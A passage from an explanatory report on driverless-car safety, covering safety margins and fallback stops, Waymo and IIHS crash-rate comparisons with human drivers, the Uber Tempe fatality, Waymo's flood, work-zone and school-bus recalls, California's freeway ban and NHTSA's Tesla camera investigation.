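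Both margins prevented every collision, but with the ensemble the car usually stopped permanently. This can be safe for a small vehicle in front of a cardboard star, but on a freeway it may cause a crash.

The mathematical guarantee for the better-performing filter did not hold. It requires the true error to stay within the margin, but with the single-network score, the margin covered the true distance only 21% of the time and the true direction 54% of the time. The car still avoided collisions, perhaps because a partial correction was enough for one stationary obstacle.

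Of the three approaches, only this one is designed to adapt to shift, and it works to the extent that the uncertainty score rises with the error. The test shapes were very different from the training ones, and the scores separated the two almost perfectly. Out-of-distribution detectors do much worse on real roads, and when a detector classifies a strange object as ordinary, the margin stays narrow.

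### Rule-based checkers and safe stops

A rule-based checker applies explicit traffic and physics rules to the planned path. The same 2017 paper in which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued for redundant sensors contains a well-known rule for the distance to the vehicle ahead:

d = v_r × t + ½ a t² + (v_r + a t)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rule allows for the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a for its response time t and then brakes at b_r, while the front car brakes at up to b_f. If both cars travel at 18 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 19 metres.

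The formula contains no neural network and does not change with the weather, but its inputs do. If perception places the front car at 22 metres when it is at 16, the checker can approve a distance that breaks its own rule. If perception misses the car altogether, the checker has no vehicle to apply the rule to. Rain also reduces braking, so the fixed values of b_r and b_f can become wrong. A checker is more useful under shift when it has a separate source of data. For example, it could stop the car for any solid object in its path without classifying the object. Such a checker would not depend on labels, but it would still depend on a sensor, which the same fog can also block.

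When the car can no longer drive reliably, the last resort is to stop in a safe place. Yun and Azizan describe several methods that switch to a fallback controller once a detector flags an unfamiliar input, and note that the switch may come too late. A gentle stop from 40 miles per hour, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about nine seconds and 80 metres. The car still has to perceive the road while it brakes, and has to find the shoulder if it is to stop there. If fog has cut its reliable range to 50 metres, it cannot reliably see the whole stopping distance, so it must brake harder or have slowed down earlier.

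A safe stop therefore depends on the car noticing the problem in time and still perceiving well enough to carry out the manoeuvre. It is reasonable to assume both when rain gradually gets heavier or a lens gets dirty, but the assumption fails when the detector confidently mislabels a single object, because nothing triggers the stop. Stopping also has risks that depend on the place and the traffic behind, and heavy fog can make every car in a fleet stop at once.

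## Crash rates of deployed driverless fleets

Crashes on public roads result from a combination of perception, planning, weather and other people's driving that no test fully reproduces. Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how far the cars drove, and among American operators, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a full comparison with human drivers.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

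By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle). Waymo's latest release, published on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages on Waymo's safety page. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method to those counts, with no allowance for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

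| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo, per million miles | Benchmark, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The exact Poisson method finds the range of long-run averages that could plausibly have produced a count. If Waymo's cars averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, they would have three or fewer 2.5% of the time; if they averaged 0.6, they would have three or more 2.5% of the time. The interval for the three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which is wide but far below 58.

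The reductions have been stable. Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million. The cities differ more:

| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes | Reduction in airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
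| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Differences in the benchmark therefore account for most of the variation in Waymo's crash reductions relative to human drivers.

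Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its page lists a 100% reduction in each city. In Atlanta, the human benchmark predicts only about 1.9 such crashes, and drivers who crashed at that rate would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, the benchmark predicts about ten, so luck is very unlikely to explain the absence of crashes there.

Waymo's improvement over the benchmark is greatest for crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists compared with 65. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only about half, and these make up nearly half of its total.

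Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed version of this analysis covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval from 87% to 99%, and no statistically significant increase in any of the 11 crash types. Nearly four-fifths of the current miles came after the study, and the reduction at intersections is still 96%.

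### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Anyone can check Waymo's crash count because it comes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, under a 2021 rule called the Standing General Order. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault and counts injuries to anyone involved, not only its passengers. It excludes crashes where nothing touched its car or the car was parked in a proper space, because such vehicles are also left out of police data.

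Waymo relies on the police report for serious injuries and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot obtain one in time. With only three serious crashes counted, a few missing reports could matter, although even two more such crashes would leave a 91% reduction.

The human benchmark uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each driver has had one crash in 100 miles, but dividing one crash by 200 miles would halve the rate. Nationally, counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe, with 1.9 crashes per million miles instead of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

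Police records also miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag and serious-injury crashes are not corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

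Finally, Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. It divides each city into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's miles there. This use of importance weighting corrects only for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8.

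Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. If Waymo drives more at night than other drivers do, the current benchmark is probably too low and understates Waymo's reduction in crash rate. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) describes two newer Waymo studies that adjust for time of day.

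### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts from the same federal reports, for July 2021 to December 2024. At that time the federal reporting order covered almost any contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

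After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads, crashes under manual control and incidents that were not crashes, the researchers had 736 crashes from all companies. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, disregarding damage to expensive sensors. They marked only 22% "yes" or "maybe". The federal reports record police involvement in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". The judgements therefore seem consistent, and probably a little harsh on the driverless cars.

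Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
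| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin result provides almost no statistical evidence. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance, so one fewer crash would have turned the 4% increase into a 48% reduction. (The paper gets 3% because it rounds its rates first; IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%.) In San Francisco, the exact Poisson method gives an interval from 4% to 58% fewer crashes, so it is fairly clear that crashes were reduced, but not by how much.

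### Why the two comparisons differ

Much of the gap between 68% and 82% comes from counting different crashes. Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The 68% also includes minor crashes, where Waymo's advantage seems to be smaller.

The larger disagreement is over the injury crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco, which Teoh and colleagues put at 1.27 per million miles and Waymo's benchmark puts at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure to about 1.87. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the dense streets where Waymo's cars drive.

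Waymo's approach matches its own driving more closely, but it depends on crash and mileage estimates for small areas. The IIHS approach is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. As a rough check, Waymo's current San Francisco injury crash rate of 0.67 is 47% lower than the unadjusted human rate of 1.27, though the two rates cover different years. The choice of benchmark therefore greatly changes the size of the reduction in San Francisco, but not its direction.

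Police practice may also explain why the IIHS reduction is so small in San Francisco. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area but only 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes, which makes the overall human rate look low, rather than because people there are worse at avoiding injury. Waymo (2025) stopped showing police-reported crashes on its main page partly because California's records leave out many crashes that only damage property. Arizona also has a lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage compared with California's $1,000.

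### Empty cars, rare deaths and new software

Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles with no passenger who could be hurt, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal reports from all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those with an occupied driverless car and 14% of those with an empty one. The figure for human drivers was 66%. Jang calculated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars.

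Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes that deployed airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. Jang's figures can be used to correct roughly for empty cars. If their crashes had injured people as often as crashes of occupied cars, Waymo would have had about 56% more injury crashes, or about 285 instead of 183, which is still 72% below the benchmark. Whether to count the benefit of empty cars depends on the purpose of the comparison. A city that wants fewer injuries gains from it, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel the gain.

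Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets. At that rate, a driver would average about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, but would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure requires a record without any deaths.

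The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo points out that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research and that recent miles dominate the total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. But a bad release could easily go unnoticed in the average. If one version ran for two weeks, or about 8 million miles, and doubled the injury-crash rate, it would add about five crashes to the 183, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

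Both comparisons use an average of human drivers that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This average is the right benchmark for deciding whether driverless cars improve on current human driving, but it is too low a standard for deciding whether they drive as well as a careful person could. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel.

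In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared insurance claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers, so the results do not depend on whether anyone called the police. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

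### Operators without published mileage

Results for Waymo do not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless fleets in San Francisco and found that cars from Cruise, which has since stopped operating driverless cars, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The comparison is preliminary because each fleet had driven about a million miles or less, but both companies were driving in the same city.

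According to Teoh and colleagues, other American operators publish little or no mileage data. The federal order requires them to report crashes but not miles. In an April 2026 comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) described the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies also report miles by month and location, listing driverless and supervised miles separately.

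A change to the order in June 2025 made minor crashes harder to compare. Companies now have to report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, involves only one vehicle, or involves the automated car striking something. They must therefore report a light bump by the automated car but may not have to report an equally light bump from another driver. No human crash data follow this rule, so Waymo dropped its comparison of all property-damage crashes. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or a deployed airbag.

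Jang compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which avoids the need for mileage data. A language model sorted the federal crash descriptions into the categories used in police data. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. But these shares can't show which cars are safer, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares.

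Identifying driverless crashes in the federal data takes care because companies record the operator type differently. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and might mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's.

Tesla is harder to compare with Waymo. Before the planned launch of Tesla's driverless service in Austin, InsideEVs judged Waymo more open about its safety data, although Tesla had made large claims about its Full Self-Driving software. A human driver supervises that software in privately owned cars, so a researcher comparing the two companies' driverless cars would need Tesla's crash and mileage data for those cars separately from its data for supervised ones.

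The American order does not cover crashes in China. A Chinese operator's safety figure would be comparable with Waymo's only if it counted crashes of the same severity, included them regardless of fault, and used a local human benchmark with similar corrections. The two San Francisco benchmarks differ by a factor of five, so a percentage from a Chinese operator would mean little without details of its benchmark.

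### Perception errors inside the average

A fleet's crash rate measures the whole system, including the people around it. Most of the crashes seem to start with someone else. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of 64 crashes. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hit the Waymo car 13 times and the Waymo car hit the other vehicle twice.

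Even if perception errors caused all ten crashes, the rate would be one such crash per five million miles. Converting this rate into an error rate for the classifier requires knowing how many objects the cars encountered and how often they recovered from a mistake. A detector that missed one pedestrian in 1,000 for half a second could produce the same crash record as one that missed one in a million, if the car nearly always still had room to stop.

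An average crash rate can also hide worse performance in some conditions. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may drive a larger share of their miles at night than people do, or they may perform worse then. If half of their miles were at night, their crash rate would be about a third lower at night than by day. If a fifth were, the night rate would be 2.7 times the day rate. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by time of day, so their data are consistent with both explanations.

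The figures also do not cover every condition in which the cars may later drive. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and therefore the freeway work zones in the earlier example. Waymo also acknowledges that its current cities get no appreciable snow. The results from Atlanta are encouraging evidence about new places, since Waymo's cars had about 7 injury crashes there, compared with about 56 expected from the benchmark. But Waymo chose the city and prepared for it, so the result does not show how the cars would handle a change that nobody had prepared for.

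Suppose Waymo expanded to a city where 5% of driving is in snow, and snow made its injury-crash rate ten times as high. Its average rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.97 per million miles. That would still be 74% below the current benchmark of 3.77, even though the cars would have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in snow. To find the problem, the company would have to count crashes and miles in snow separately.

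## Crash investigations, recalls and suspensions

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo reported 11 such entries for the autumn. None caused a collision, so a crash rate would not include them, and the published comparisons with human drivers do not cover freeways. The public learns of such failures mainly from accident reports, recall filings and regulators' orders.

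These documents can also help separate recognition failures, in which the car does not detect something or mislabels it, from response failures, in which the car detects it but does the wrong thing. The remedies differ, because more training images of floods will do little for a car that already detects the water but still drives into it.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, is still the most detailed public account of a classifier's role in a death.

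The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 metres away. The software then kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
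| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software recorded where each object had been, but it used those positions for prediction only while the label stayed the same. Each time the label changed, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no earlier positions. One position is not enough to calculate a speed, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that an object labeled as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

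Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved nearly 6 metres sideways between the first detection and the last "other" label, well over the width of a lane. A tracker that kept her earlier positions and ignored the labels could have measured that movement. The wrong labels were a recognition failure, but they did so much harm because the design made her motion history depend on the labels.

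Uber's system never applied the label "pedestrian". The NTSB found that Uber had not designed the system to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The developers had in effect assumed that pedestrians would cross only at crosswalks, which was wrong on that road.

The car then failed to respond in time. It planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact there was no longer room, and the software began a one-second pause before any emergency braking. Uber had added this pause because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the human operator to take over during it. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the pause, it would have hit her at about 18 miles per hour.

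Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, varying how the pedestrian moved, and the car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Putting the operator's failure first is reasonable for a test car with a human in charge, but a driverless car has nobody to take over during the pause.

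Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It removed the software's delay before braking and changed the tracker so that objects kept their history when their labels changed. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, the software identified the pedestrian from 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the changes fixed this sequence of errors, but much weaker evidence about other sequences, because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent.

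### Flooded roads

American manufacturers that find a safety defect must report it to the regulator, NHTSA, and provide a remedy, which for a self-driving car is usually new software. NHTSA publishes the report, which gives the manufacturer's own account of what went wrong.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mile-per-hour limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". It described the defect as a risk that its cars may slow down for such water on faster roads but not stop. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, every Waymo car that could drive without a human.

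On this account it was a response failure. But the word "potentially" does not specify what probability the network gave to deep water. Slowing down without stopping can be the right choice when a serious hazard is possible but very unlikely, as in the earlier pedestrian example. If the network gave deep water a probability of 1% when it should have given 60%, the planner may have responded correctly to a bad estimate. If the network gave it 60%, the fault was in the planner. Waymo's filing does not include the probability, and the form's space for the cause is blank.

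Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the cars reacted to water. It is a sensible stopgap because the car does not have to judge the water's depth. However, it depends on predicting where floods will be, so it would not help with a burst water main on a dry day. NHTSA treated the restrictions as temporary and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

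### Work zones in the spring

The freeway entries began in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

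On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Two very different faults could send a car into a lane closed off by cones. Suppose the car is beside a line of cones when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The planner could treat the gap between two cones as an escape route and steer into the closed lane, even though the network had labelled every cone correctly. A better cone detector would not prevent this. Alternatively, the network might have detected each cone but failed to identify the line of cones as a lane closure.

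Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It covered the 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human. The first version of the filing, which Waymo sent to NHTSA on 17 June, promised software improvements in general terms. The amended version of 2 July lists what changed:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
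- It gives them more weight against other hazards.
- It slows the car when the car may already be inside one, and responds better there to emergency vehicles.
- Waymo's staff identify planned closures in advance and can give a car more remote help if it enters one.

The listed measures cover recognition, response and cases where both fail. They are a stronger remedy than retraining a classifier would have been. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. In a statement in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had told state and federal regulators itself.

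### California's freeway ban

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes these counts from Waymo's November recall documents.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closures | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving and improved awareness of closures |
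| 18 May | 7 in the Bay Area | Stopped driverless freeway trips, then issued a recall and new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped driverless freeway trips and issued a second recall |

The spring figures are minimums, because Waymo's June filing also refers to "other events" without counting them.

In the best-known autumn case, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department calls the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones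 with workers and equipment. The department also noted that the Burlingame entry happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. The order applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, these are Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Service on surface streets continued everywhere.

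The ban has no end date. Before the DMV lifts it, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Rivers reported that at the end of November, Waymo's cars were still off the freeways and the company was still working on a permanent remedy. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the entire driverless fleet.

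Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It also cited its low crash rates. Both points are true, but neither addresses the DMV's concern. By the zero-failure calculation, 11 entries without a collision show only that the chance of a collision per entry is below about 24%, which is too high to reassure anyone who works behind the cones. The crash rates don't address the concern either, because they exclude freeways.

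### How much a recurrence shows

Waymo intended its 6 November update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the November filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

The entries on 9 November are fairly strong evidence that the update had not nearly solved the problem, provided that the cars had received it and were driving on freeways as much as before. They are only weak evidence that it did nothing. The eight earlier entries presumably include the three at Burlingame, which leaves at most six separate occasions in 37 days. By a rough calculation, the chance of at least one more occasion in the next three days was about 38% at that rate, 22% if the update had halved the rate, and 5% if it had cut the rate by 90%.

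The June software is harder to judge. The cars returned to freeways in late June, and the entries that Waymo reported in November date from October onwards. The software may have prevented many entries over the summer while Waymo's freeway mileage grew, or there may have been few closures of the kind the cars mishandle. Deciding between these explanations requires monthly counts of the closures the cars passed.

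Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. A car that stops for a bus has usually recognised it, so the cars mainly failed to respond correctly.

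Austin's school district listed at least five violations that occurred after Waymo told it the software was fixed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

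One likely reason for such recurrences is that engineers test a fix on recordings of the incidents that prompted it, and a fix that works on those work-zone layouts can fail on others. The Phoenix cars missed signs on a ramp, for example, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones beside a moving lane.

### Police directing traffic

The DMV's order also cites an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, usually so that crews can clear debris or a crash. The Waymo car moved onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

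The car probably detected the police vehicles, since it steered around them, but it missed the instruction to stay behind them. An open lane beside a slow vehicle is usually a good place to overtake, but during a traffic break it is effectively closed. The flashing lights and weaving were visible, so this was a rare input with a stable label rather than concept shift.

Waymo's second November recall concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Waymo issued it after a collision in which one of its cars followed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember the last signal and wait. The car may not have stored it, much as Uber's software did not keep Herzberg's earlier positions, but Waymo's public description does not give the internal cause. Waymo finished updating the fleet for this fault on 6 November,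 two weeks before it filed the recall.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is partly social behaviour, and that companies will have to solve unusual situations one at a time as their cars meet them. Hogan is optimistic that recalls will let companies do this, and thinks the car on Interstate 280 would probably have avoided hitting anyone. The first part of the argument is convincing, because nobody can list every improvised arrangement of police and traffic in advance. The optimism about recalls depends on each fix lasting, which the work-zone and school-bus records give reason to doubt.

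### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A car can also fail to recognise that its sensors have stopped working well. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software centres on this problem. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y, which left the software dependent on cameras.

The investigation, numbered EA26002, is an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the American site Electrek, says the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. One crash killed someone and another caused an injury. In all nine, FSD was on and sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view.

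NHTSA wants to know whether the software noticed the degradation and warned the driver in time. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 65 miles per hour towards a stopped vehicle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 104 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.6 seconds at its initial speed. A warning two seconds before impact can therefore make the crash less severe but cannot prevent it.

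A crash of this kind can happen because the software fails to detect that its cameras are degraded, detects it too late, or gives a timely warning that the driver misses. NHTSA's questions also cover missed warnings and a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the degraded-performance warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. That change would have made no difference if the software never detected the problem.

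NHTSA has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar saves us" (translated from a Chinese report). The agency thinks the document may show that Tesla knew about weaknesses in relying on cameras alone. The title is weak evidence, because one team may have written the document to argue for a sensor that others had good reasons to reject. The test records and data that NHTSA requested with it would be much more informative. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, due by 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for missing the deadline.

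Tesla maintains that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, and it warns in its manuals that bright light and bad weather can impair the cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, privately conceded that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no radar available at the time was good enough. He has since argued publicly that extra sensors can make a car less safe when they disagree with the cameras.

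Disagreement is a real problem in redundant systems, as the trade-off between false alarms and misses shows, but relying on human supervision is a weak defence against glare and fog. Low sun that blinds a forward camera often dazzles the driver too, and fog hides the same vehicle from both, so the software and its human backup fail from a common cause.

Glare, fog and dust persist for a while, so they should also be easier to detect than a single unfamiliar object. A car that cannot detect these conditions reliably is unlikely to do better with an unfamiliar object in clear air.

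### One fault in every car

In its flood and work-zone filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. This is normal for software recalls, since the cars run the same code. The estimate can be far lower in a recall for a badly made part, because only some of the parts are faulty.

Because the cars share the fault, incidents come in clusters. Waymo's 13 listed entries in the spring happened on only three dates. If 100 Waymo cars passed closures in the Bay Area on 18 May, and each independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of driving in, the probability that seven or more would do so is about two in 100 billion. The cars were evidently reacting in the same way to the same kind of layout, so the 13 entries are statistically closer to three events.

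Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) mentions an earlier recall over how Waymo's software predicted the movement of a towed vehicle. The recall followed two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023. A Waymo car struck a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup.

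A shared fault can do far more harm as a fleet grows. The Tesla investigation covers more than 700 times as many vehicles as Waymo's November recall. But a company can also correct a shared fault across its whole fleet at once. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to every vehicle within a day and its June software within two weeks, faster than any driver training programme could change human behaviour.

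Developers can limit the damage by giving new software to a few cars first. This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. In the autumn, cars across the whole fleet entered closures about six times in 37 days. If 5% of the fleet had tried the software first, it would have taken about four months on average to see one case. A developer who waited two weeks would most likely have seen none and released the software to every car.

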